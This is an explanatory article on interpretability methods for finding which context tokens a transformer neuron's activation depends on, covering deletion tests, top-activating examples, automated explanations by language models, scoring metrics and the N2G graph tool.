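# Methods for Testing Which Input Tokens a Neuron's Activation Depends On

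## What it means for a neuron's activation to depend on a token

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, including the outputs of neurons, small units that each produce one number at every position in the text. A neuron might produce a high number at the word "Peace" whenever "Nobel" comes just before it, and roughly zero everywhere else. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how such models work internally, want to know what a given neuron responds to. A narrower part of that question, which is easier to test, is which words in a particular text caused the neuron's high output and which just happened to be there.

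To find which tokens a neuron's activation depends on, researchers look for patterns in the texts that activate it most, or they delete, swap or insert tokens and measure how the activation changes. They also use gradients to divide the activation into shares for the input tokens, or try to infer the dependence from the model's weights alone. These methods can give conflicting results for the same neuron on the same text, often because "depends on" covers several different relations. Distinguishing these relations requires some knowledge of how a token's influence reaches a neuron.

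### How a token reaches a neuron

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words or, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, smaller pieces of words. For instance, the name "Eiffel" may consist of three tokens, " E", "iff" and "el", the first of which includes the space before the name.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token position, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. At first, this vector encodes only the token and its position in the text. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and every block adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe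 it as a communication channel through which all the layers exchange information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after any layer as the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added up to that point.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel. At position t a head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and at every position j it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

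A(t, j) = exp(score(t, j)) / Σ exp(score(t, m)), summing over all positions m ≤ t.

The weights are positive and add up to one. The head then multiplies the weighted sum of the value vectors by one more matrix and adds the result to position t. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions information comes from, while values determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable.

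A token can influence a later position in two ways. Its value vector may carry relevant information, or its key may draw attention weight away from other tokens, which can matter even if the token has no relevant content. For example, if a head gives three tokens equal scores, each has weight 1/3. Removing one raises the weight of each of the other two to 1/2, although their scores have not changed.

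A large attention weight on position j does not necessarily mean that token j matters. After the first layer, the vector at position j also contains information from earlier tokens, and the head may be passing on that information instead.

The MLP works on each position separately. Its neurons follow the formula

a = Act(w_in · r + b),

where r is the residual stream at the position, w_in is the neuron's vector of input weights, b is a constant called the bias, and Act is a nonlinear function. The simplest choice for Act is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The dot product w_in · r is large when r points in the direction of w_in. The activation is the number a, measured after the nonlinearity; Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve the word "neuron" for the same quantity.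 The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of r before each block. For a fixed text this is close to multiplication by a constant, but an edit to the text can change the constant.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example that involves both attention and MLP blocks. In a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture. If each word contributes 1 to the neuron's dot product and the bias is −1, the neuron computes a logical AND, since its activation is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 with both words present and ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 with only one.

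Most recent models use a more complicated neuron. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced ReLU and its smooth relative GELU, and the most common variant, SwiGLU, appears in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A neuron of this type has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

a = Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r),

where Swish is roughly a smooth ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that such a neuron can have a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one, since the second factor can take either sign. A token may matter because it makes the gate factor large, or because it sets the size or sign of the other factor. "Lowering" the activation also becomes ambiguous, because a negative activation that moves to zero has gone up and yet the neuron has gone quiet.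 Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, deal with this by treating each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. At high activations each half responds to approximately one direction in the residual stream, so the simple formula remains a fair guide there.

### Why later tokens cannot matter

In a model that processes text from left to right, the sum in the attention formula stops at position t. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes this restriction as a mask that leaves only the lower triangle of the attention matrix. As a result, no token after position t can affect a neuron at position t. This can be proved layer by layer. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there. Suppose that at some layer the vector at every position j depends only on tokens 1 to j. The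 next attention block gives position t a weighted sum over positions up to t, which depends only on tokens 1 to t. The MLP then uses only the vector at position t. The property therefore holds at the next layer, and so at every layer.

The firing token is the token at which the researcher measures the neuron's activation, and the context tokens are the tokens before it. Only these tokens can affect the activation. When a neuron fires at "Peace" in "the Nobel Peace Prize ceremony", the words "Prize" and "ceremony" do not affect its activation, even if they would fit an explanation of the neuron.

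### Neurons and learned features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. A common explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that for large language models this is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature, and its value on an internal vector x is

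f = Act(w_enc · (x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where w_enc is the feature's own weight vector and the two b terms are learned constants. This has the same shape as the neuron formula. Every test of token dependence therefore carries over, with f in the place of a.

The field is less sure than it once was that neurons are the wrong unit to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, so a description in terms of neurons was as compact as one in terms of SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are learned sparse substitutes for an MLP layer. The neurons were about as interpretable as the learned features at their highest activations, but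 noticeably less so across the whole range of activations. A neuron's strongest activations may depend on quite different tokens from its moderate ones, so a finding about token dependence applies first to one activation on one text, and extending it to the neuron as a whole takes more evidence.

### Necessary, sufficient, redundant and inhibitory tokens

For a given text and firing token, a token or group of tokens is necessary if changing it, while leaving the rest of the text alone, makes the activation disappear. It is sufficient if the activation survives when everything else changes. Tests of context tokens normally leave the firing token in place, because otherwise there is no comparable position at which to measure the activation. Barez and colleagues define necessity and sufficiency in the same way for model components, by removing a component or leaving only that component active.

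Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. For the "Nobel Peace" neuron, both words are necessary and neither is sufficient. For a neuron that computes a logical OR of two tokens, each token is sufficient and neither is necessary. The two tokens are redundant, so the neuron still activates if one is removed and the other remains.

Some tokens are inhibitory, meaning that removing them raises the neuron's activation. A neuron that fires at "die" as the German article might respond less after a run of English words, because those words contribute negatively to w_in · r. A token can also inhibit the neuron by taking attention weight that would otherwise go to a token that raises the activation.

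Activations vary in degree, and few edits bring one exactly to zero. It is therefore more practical to call a token essential if changing it lowers the activation substantially, and incidental if changing it makes little difference. The researcher chooses the threshold and should state it.

### The alternative

All of these definitions refer to changing a token, which a researcher can do in several ways. Deleting the token moves every later token one place to the left and may make the sentence ungrammatical. Blanking it keeps the position but fills it with zeros or a neutral filler. If the researcher replaces it with another token, the result depends on which token they choose.

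This choice also arises outside the study of neurons. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) unifies 26 methods of explaining machine-learning models in a framework where each method simulates removing part of the input. The methods differ in how they remove it, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise the effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". An experiment that contrasts the two can find the parts of a model that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss any part that responds in the same way to every political leader. The same problem arises when testing input tokens. A neuron that fires after the name of any head of government would have the same activation if "Biden" replaced "Merkel", but would not fire if "table" did. Whether the activation depends on "Merkel" therefore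 varies with the replacement token, and a claim that it does is incomplete unless it includes that token.

The size of the edit also matters, because deleting a whole word can show that its tokens are essential as a group but not which of them are essential. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gives the example of a neuron that fires at " Tower" in the text " E|iff|el| Tower", where the bars mark the boundaries between tokens. An investigator might find that deleting either "Eiffel" or "Tower" eliminates the activation, while deleting all the words before the name has no effect. These results could suggest that the neuron depends on the whole name, when it may depend only on " E", "iff" and " Tower", with any token in the third place, since the first two tokens almost identify the name. Nanda concedes that the case is somewhat contrived and that one may reasonably not care about a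 missing "el", but he argues that the same kind of oversight can hide larger effects.

### A toy neuron

Redundancy causes more trouble than any of this, and a small invented neuron shows why. Suppose a model needs to recognise computer code, and three tokens in the context count as cues: "import", "class" and "return". Each is also an ordinary English word, so one alone proves little. Two together are good evidence, and a third adds nothing that the model needs. Write s for the number of different cues present. The neuron's activation at the firing token is

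g(s) = s − 1, clipped to the range from 0 to 1,

which gives 0, 0, 1 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

A single ReLU neuron that took in s directly could not do this, since ReLU(s − 1) reaches 2 when all three cues are present. Earlier layers have to do the clipping. Three attention heads can each put nearly all their weight on one cue and add one unit to the residual stream at the firing token. If a head's cue is missing, its weight goes to the first token of the text, where the value vector is zero, so the head adds nothing. The residual stream then holds s. In the next MLP, one neuron computes ReLU(s − 1) and another computes ReLU(s − 2), and the layer adds the first result to the stream and subtracts the second. The difference is 0, 0, 1, 1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3. The toy neuron is one layer later and passes this number through unchanged.

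Deleting any one cue from a text that contains all three lowers s from 3 to 2, and the activation stays at 1. Deleting any two lowers s to 1, and the activation drops to 0. The table compares these results with those for three other neurons that also have an activation of 1 on the full text.

| Rule | No cue deleted | One deleted | Two deleted | All deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant output, whatever the cues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
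| Any one cue is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any two cues are enough (the toy neuron) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three cues needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting one token at a time gives only the first two columns of numbers. These distinguish the neuron that needs all three cues, but they are identical for the other three neurons, one of which does not depend on the cues at all. Single deletions therefore cannot settle whether a neuron depends on a token. A drop in activation is good evidence that the token matters relative to its absence, but if there is no drop, the token could be anything from completely irrelevant to part of a large joint effect. Ferrando and colleagues describe the common practice of removing a token and observing the model's prediction, and state the usual inference when nothing changes: "we conclude that the i-th token has no influence". Applied to the toy neuron, that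 inference would rule out each of the three cues in turn, even though together they are the whole cause of the activation.

Restoring cues one at a time also fails to reveal that the toy neuron depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda show that breaking one part at a time finds every part of an AND, and that restoring one part at a time finds every part of an OR, but the toy neuron is neither. Restoring one cue to a text with none raises s from 0 to 1 but leaves the activation at 0. Each cue therefore looks irrelevant both when it is removed and when it is restored.

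The test result also changes with the text, even though the neuron stays the same. If only "import" and "class" occur, deleting either one stops the neuron from activating. Both tokens are therefore essential here, although they tested as incidental in the longer text.

Redundancy also occurs outside invented examples. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that take over a task when an experimenter disables the head that normally performs it. They cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Backup heads are redundant components, not redundant tokens, but tokens in ordinary text are often redundant too. For example, almost any word in a German paragraph is evidence that the paragraph is in German.

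Methods that divide the activation into shares do not remove the difficulty, because they give different answers. On the full text, the gradient, which measures the effect of a very small change, gives each cue zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, which average over partial versions of the input, give each cue a third. Deleting tokens in combination would show how the toy neuron depends on its cues, since there are only eight combinations to test. A context of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 subsets, so a researcher can test only a tiny fraction of the subsets and needs some reason, such as a shared word or topic, to suspect that particular tokens substitute for one another.

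## Reading the texts on which a neuron fires

A researcher who does not yet know which tokens to delete can start by reading texts on which the neuron fires. They run the model over a large collection of texts, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the texts with the highest activations, called top-activating examples. Then they look for something these texts share. If the neuron fires at "Peace" in all of them and "Nobel" comes just before it each time, the researcher can reasonably guess that the activation depends on both words. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes analyses of this kind as possibly the most frequent in research on neurons. Such analyses also take little compute, because one pass over the texts provides examples for every neuron in the model.

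Nanda's 2022 website Neuroscope has a page for each neuron in a range of language models, showing the 20 texts that activated it most. One neuron in a one-layer model fires at "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts and crafts blogs. Later projects applied the method to larger models. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* describes feeding 4 million snippets to Llama 3 8B and keeping 32 for each of its 458,752 neurons. It ranked the snippets by the activation at their 96th token, so every firing token had exactly 95 tokens of context before it.

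Pages like these usually colour the tokens by activation, which is easy to misread because the colour marks the tokens on which the neuron fires, not the context tokens that made it fire. Text after the firing token can also mislead, since it cannot affect the activation. GLUScope cuts each text off two tokens after the firing token. *ADAG* (2026), which uses a language model to describe neurons, includes a reminder in its prompt that the description should depend only on words before the activation. Excerpts can also leave out relevant earlier text. One explanation method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring neurons and SAE features, uses 24 tokens around the highest activation, so an essential token 100 places earlier would not appear.

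### Language models as readers

Reading 20 texts for each of several hundred thousand neurons would take a person a long time, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do it for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model also made by OpenAI. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and generated explanations from the 20 that activated each neuron most. GPT-4 received the tokens with their activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. Then, given only the explanation and a text, GPT-4 simulated the neuron by predicting its activation at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and about 0 if the explanation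 doesn't help predict the activations.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than human-written ones.

The research lab Transluce produced a stronger version the following year. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for strongly positive and strongly negative activations. The explainer is given 10 to 20 top-activating examples with the firing tokens marked. It generates 25 descriptions, and a simulator trained for the purpose selects the one that best predicts activations on other texts. The examples for one neuron included a notice to shareholders, a Russian passage about datasets and an Italian one about black holes. Four candidate descriptions,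 most of them about technical terms or similar topics, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. A fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The neuron was apparently responding to spelling rather than topic.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, even though the expert could see the score and revise. The cost was about five cents per neuron.

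Much of this design is still in use. Neuronpedia offers OpenAI's method, with modifications from May 2025. The main change has been in the choice of texts the explainer reads. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its own method with one that samples 15 texts from a feature's top 1,000 activations, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical pipeline as sampling from the whole activation range. Some systems also go beyond a single round of reading. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a language-model agent that generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about SAE features.

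### Tokens that travel together

Even with better readers, the main weakness of the method is that certain words often occur together in natural text. The neuron that fires at "the" after "love" may depend on "love", on the craft vocabulary earlier in the comment, or on both. If nearly all the examples contain both, reading them more carefully will not show which of these is true.

A word can easily appear in all of a neuron's top texts without affecting its activation. Suppose a neuron fires at "Prize" because "Nobel" came earlier, and 98 per cent of such texts also contain "laureate" before the firing token. Even if "laureate" has no effect on the neuron, the chance that it appears in all of the top 20 texts is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. When it does, a reader cannot tell from the list which of the two words the neuron depends on. About 20 texts in a list of 1,000 would lack "laureate",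 so longer lists help if someone looks for the exceptions.

If a token is the same in every text, reading more texts cannot reveal whether a neuron depends on it. Choi and colleagues, for example, put the same 30-token chat prefix before every web text to match the conversations in their data, so one cannot tell from their examples whether any neuron depends on the prefix.

Reading can still rule out some claims. A text where the neuron fires strongly without "laureate" shows that it does not always need that word, and a text where "laureate" precedes "Prize" but the neuron does not fire shows that the word is not always enough. Neither text shows that the word is incidental in other texts. The toy neuron's cues, for instance, were incidental in one text and essential in another.

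### The BERT illusion

The pattern a reader finds can also depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer at a special marker at the start of the sentence, and called each number a neuron.

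Neuron 221's top examples followed a clear pattern in each of three datasets, but the patterns had nothing in common. In the Quora questions, the examples asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Any one of the datasets would have supported a confident explanation of the neuron.

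To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top-activating examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for 25 neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for 33 random directions, which were arbitrary combinations of the 768 numbers. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

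Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for the illusion. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one dataset to the next. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the top ten for almost any direction will include neighbours that resemble each other. Third, people are quick to see patterns, and some annotators found far more of them than others. Unusual sentences also added to the illusion. One Quora question about the word "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 per cent of Quora sentences filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left these unusual sentences out.

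They also looked for relations between neurons and individual words that held across datasets. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but of only 1.9 per cent in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some of the relations are real, but most of those found in one dataset did not carry over to the others.

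How far this applies to the neurons of current models is uncertain. BERT does not process text from left to right, and the 768 numbers are coordinates of a layer's output. Unlike MLP neurons, they have no activation function applied to each one, so there was less reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The annotated samples were also small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. None of these details changes the lesson about corpora, which is that a list of top examples depends on the dataset as well as the neuron.

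In reply, Nanda suggests taking the top examples from the model's training data. This removes the arbitrary choice between Quora and novels, but he considers it only a partial solution. In his interpretation, several features contribute to one neuron with different strengths, and a dataset shows only the strongest of the features it contains. The training data would therefore show the strongest feature overall but still hide the others. Sampling from it also preserves every association between words, so if "Nobel" and "laureate" appear together in the training data, they will appear together in the examples. Few developers publish their training data, which makes the method hard to apply. Gerstner and Schütze chose the model OLMo partly because its developers do, but still used a sample of only about 20 million tokens.

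### Below the top of the range

The highest activations may also reflect behaviour that is rare for the neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a study of image models, found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that inputs producing lower activations often look very different.

The tool GLUScope keeps 16 top texts for each of the four combinations of signs that a gated neuron's two factors can have. One neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo has output weights that closely match the word "again". When both factors are positive, its strongest activations follow no obvious pattern. The highest is at "door", and the next is at the end of "volcanoes". But when both are negative, the neuron fires where "again" would be a plausible next word, for example at "once".

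These readable activations make up 17 per cent of the neuron's activations, but they are weak. The Swish function never goes below about −0.28, so the product can only be small when the gate is negative, and a list of the largest positive activations leaves such cases out. Even here, the pattern is in what could come next. The activation must depend on the tokens that make "again" likely, and the examples do not show which tokens those are.

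EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tests explanations on a wider range of texts. A language model reads the explanation and predicts which texts activate the feature. The paper draws activating texts from every tenth of the activation range to check whether the explanation also covers moderate activations. It adds 20 random texts that do not activate the feature, but these are a weak test of whether the explanation is too broad, because they seldom resemble the activating texts.

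### Does the neuron fire on all and only these texts?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for near misses deliberately. In what they call the observational mode, an explanation E is a claim about a set of strings: for every string q in a test set, the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if q belongs to the set that E describes. The claim can fail in two ways, and each has its own measure:

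precision = share of the strings described by E on which the neuron fires,

recall = share of the strings on which the neuron fires that E describes.

They tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's pipeline. About 0.6 per cent of the model's neurons scored that high. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence containing each one. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

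Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so the neurons did not fire on about a third of the strings that should have activated them according to the explanations, and the explanations did not cover half of the strings that did activate them. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about a class every Wednesday evening and on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one that began with "Thursday". A neuron for "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta. Among these 300 neurons, higher scores from OpenAI's pipeline did not go with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

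The recall test is somewhat stricter than OpenAI's claim, which was only that the explanations accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. The test counts any activation above zero as firing. The precision figure is stronger evidence against the explanations, and it is directly relevant to context tokens. If a neuron fires at a year only when certain words come before it, an explanation that mentions only years will wrongly predict firing in new sentences that lack those words.

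Huang and colleagues also explain how a wrong explanation can get a high score. OpenAI's pipeline scored each explanation on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only at "2000" but is explained as firing at "2000" and "2001". The top texts all contain "2000", so scoring can reveal the mistake only if a random text contains "2001". If a fraction p of all texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − (1 − p)^5, or roughly 5p when p is small. If "2001" occurs in one text in a thousand, the error would go undetected 99.5 per cent of the time.

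The same thing happens when an explanation leaves out a context token. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI describe a neuron for "don't stop", and they credit its discoverer with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. If the explanation is only "stop", a simulator can predict a high activation at every "stop" and, as EleutherAI points out, still achieve a high correlation. The correlation stays high because the top examples all contain "don't" and the random ones seldom contain "stop".

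### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined how common this blindness is. They show that nearly every published way of scoring an explanation compares the neuron's activation on each input with a label recording whether that input fits the explanation. This let them corrupt the labels on purpose and see which scores fell.

The missing labels test randomly removes half of a correct explanation's positive labels, which makes the explanation too specific. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many, which makes it too general. A sound score should fall in both tests. A fall counted only if it was more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed only if it fell for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every version of the tests. These versions covered real neurons in image and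 language models and simulated neurons that matched their explanation perfectly.

Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU (the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the explanation fits, divided by the number where at least one is true), and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the share of real neurons for which some of the scores fell.

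| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, half top examples and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Recall cannot detect an explanation that is too general. Showing people the top examples and asking whether a description fits them measures only recall, so "animals" does as well as "pets" for a neuron that fires only on pets. Correlation is a good score on a random sample, but it fails on the mixture of top and random texts that OpenAI used, because neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 200 inputs out of 100,000, and an explanation covers those 200 plus 200 others. A random sample of 25 from the 99,800 inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire has only a 5 per cent chance of including any of the wrongly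 covered ones.

The mixture is popular because random texts are mostly uninformative and labelling them costs money. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest still oversampling the top texts but correcting the score for the oversampling. Transluce's scores have the same problem, because 20 of the 25 texts used for each score are top examples. The average of 0.61 is therefore weak evidence of whether the descriptions are too broad, although the comparison with the human expert used the same scoring for both. Choi and colleagues report that early users of their descriptions needed a score based on precision.

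For token dependence, the extra labels test matters more. Oikarinen and colleagues note that "bird" is too general an explanation for a neuron that fires only on flying birds. "Stop" is too general in the same way for a neuron that fires only on "don't stop". A score that fails this test will often not detect that an explanation leaves out an essential context token.

A score that passes both tests still cannot separate tokens that always occur together. If "Nobel" and "laureate" appear in exactly the same texts of a dataset, "texts with Nobel" and "texts with laureate" produce identical lists of labels, so all 18 scores must rate them equally. A high score can support the hypothesis that a neuron depends on "Nobel", but it equally supports every other description that fits the same texts. OpenAI warned that even its own high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar texts "since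 they are simply describing a correlation". To show that "Nobel" is essential in a given text, a researcher needs a second text that differs in that word and as little else as possible. A corpus rarely contains one, so the researcher usually has to write it.

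## Deleting and truncating tokens

The quickest way to write such a text is to remove something from one on which the neuron fires. A researcher can delete a single token, or truncate the text by cutting everything before some point, and then measure the activation at the firing token again. With 100 context tokens, deleting each one in turn takes 100 runs of the model, and so does trying every truncation. Truncation has the advantage of leaving a short text that is enough to make the neuron fire.

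*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool, short for Neuron to Graph, that truncates texts, blanks the remaining tokens and stores the results as a graph. A longer paper by the same group, *Neuron to Graph* (2023), applies the tool to every neuron of a small model. Few researchers still use it in its original form, but later work reuses its steps, and most of its errors can occur in any deletion test.

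### From 20 texts to a graph

N2G begins with the 20 top-activating texts that Neuroscope lists for a neuron, each 1,024 tokens long. In each text, it picks the token with the highest activation as the firing token and discards everything after it. It then runs the model on the firing token alone, adds the preceding tokens one at a time from right to left, and stops when the activation reaches half of its value in the full text.

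Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 at "Prize" in "She won the Nobel Peace Prize". Its activation is 0 on "Prize" alone, 1 on "Peace Prize", and 6 on "Nobel Peace Prize". Because 6 is more than half of 8, N2G stops there and drops "She won the".

Next, N2G replaces each remaining context token with a special padding token, one at a time, and calculates the token's importance:

I = 1 − a_blank / a,

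where a is the activation on the shortened text and a_blank is the activation after the replacement. Importance is 1 if the activation disappears, 0 if it stays the same, and negative if it rises. If blanking "Nobel" lowers the activation from 6 to 1.2, "Nobel" has an importance of 0.8. If blanking "Peace" lowers it only to 5.4, "Peace" has an importance of 0.1. The first paper uses a threshold of 0.75, so "Nobel" would count as essential and "Peace" as incidental.

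*Neuron to Graph* prints the fraction upside down, as 1 − a / a_blank. This would give the essential token, "Nobel", a score of −4, lower than the score of about −0.1 for "Peace". If removing a token silenced the neuron completely, the formula would divide by zero. This is almost certainly a misprint, because high values mean high importance in the surrounding text, and *N2G* has the fraction the right way up.

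The third step looks for words that could replace the essential ones. N2G masks each essential context token, and DistilBERT, a small model that predicts masked tokens from the text on both sides, generates likely substitutes. N2G runs every new text through the model under study and keeps those in which the activation at the firing token is at least half its value before the substitution. If "World Peace Prize" brought the activation down to 1, N2G would discard it.

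Finally, N2G stores the surviving texts in a trie, a tree in which each path spells out one sequence backwards from the firing token. An essential token becomes a node that matches only that token, and an incidental one becomes an "ignore" node that matches any single token. The end of the path holds the activation, as a fraction of the neuron's maximum on the training data. The invented neuron's path would be "Prize", any token, "Nobel", end. To predict activations on a new text, N2G starts at each token and follows the tree backwards through the text. It returns the stored activation if it reaches the end of a path, and 0 otherwise.

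For display, N2G removes the ignore nodes and merges repeated tokens. One of the simpler graphs is for a layer 1 neuron that fires at "except" after any of a few other tokens. Another neuron's graph has three disconnected parts, one each for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase ("a fun, over the top") and a Swedish phrase, which makes it easy to see that the neuron is polysemantic.

The graphs separate firing tokens from context tokens, so a researcher can search the graphs by token role. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs where the same token appeared in both roles and found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens, as long as they are part of a repeated sequence such as "ab…ab". They also compared every pair of graphs in the model. In 60 pairs, both the context tokens and the firing tokens overlapped by more than 90 per cent, and one neuron in layer 1 had the same graph as one in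 layer 4.

### How well the graphs predict activations

The test model had six layers with 3,072 neurons each. Its activation function, SoLU, makes each neuron more likely to respond to a single pattern, which made the setting favourable. For each neuron, Foote and colleagues built a graph from ten of the 20 texts and tested it on the other ten. They counted the neuron as firing wherever its activation exceeded half its maximum. Building all 18,432 graphs took about 48 hours on one modest GPU.

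Two simple lookup tables built from the same ten texts served as baselines for N2G. The first stores the highest activation seen for each token and ignores context. The second also requires the five preceding tokens to match exactly.

| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | Five-token lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
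| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

In layer 0, N2G had a precision of 0.67, against 0.45 for the token lookup, which shows that it captured some context. Its recall was only slightly lower (0.84 against 0.89). The five-token lookup reached a precision of 0.97 on the few firings it predicted, so N2G still missed much of the context. By layer 5, N2G's average precision was only 0.38.

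Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to later neurons responding to more abstract concepts, which many different words can express. The first paper contrasts a small layer-0 graph, where one of a few preceding tokens is enough context, with a large layer-3 graph for software licensing. Ten texts and a handful of substitutes cannot cover every way of mentioning a licence, and the trie matches only exact tokens.

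The five-token lookup's recall rises unexpectedly in the last layer, to 0.26 from 0.16 in the layer before. About a quarter of a last-layer neuron's firings on the test texts followed the same five tokens as one of its firings on the other ten texts. Foote and colleagues suggest that neurons in later layers need longer and more specific contexts. The higher recall also suggests that the top texts for these neurons share stock phrases, which would make the test easier for every method.

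Another reason the scores are probably too high is that all the test texts are among the 20 on which the neuron fires most strongly. Like the texts used for OpenAI's scores, they include few contexts in which the tokens that usually activate the neuron fail to do so.

### Activation trajectories

If the researcher keeps pruning past half activation, the results form a curve of the activation at the firing token against the number of context tokens kept, which Foote and colleagues call an activation trajectory. They averaged the trajectories of 100 neurons in each layer and found that the curves became shallower in later layers, so neurons there needed more context on average to reach the same fraction of their full activation.

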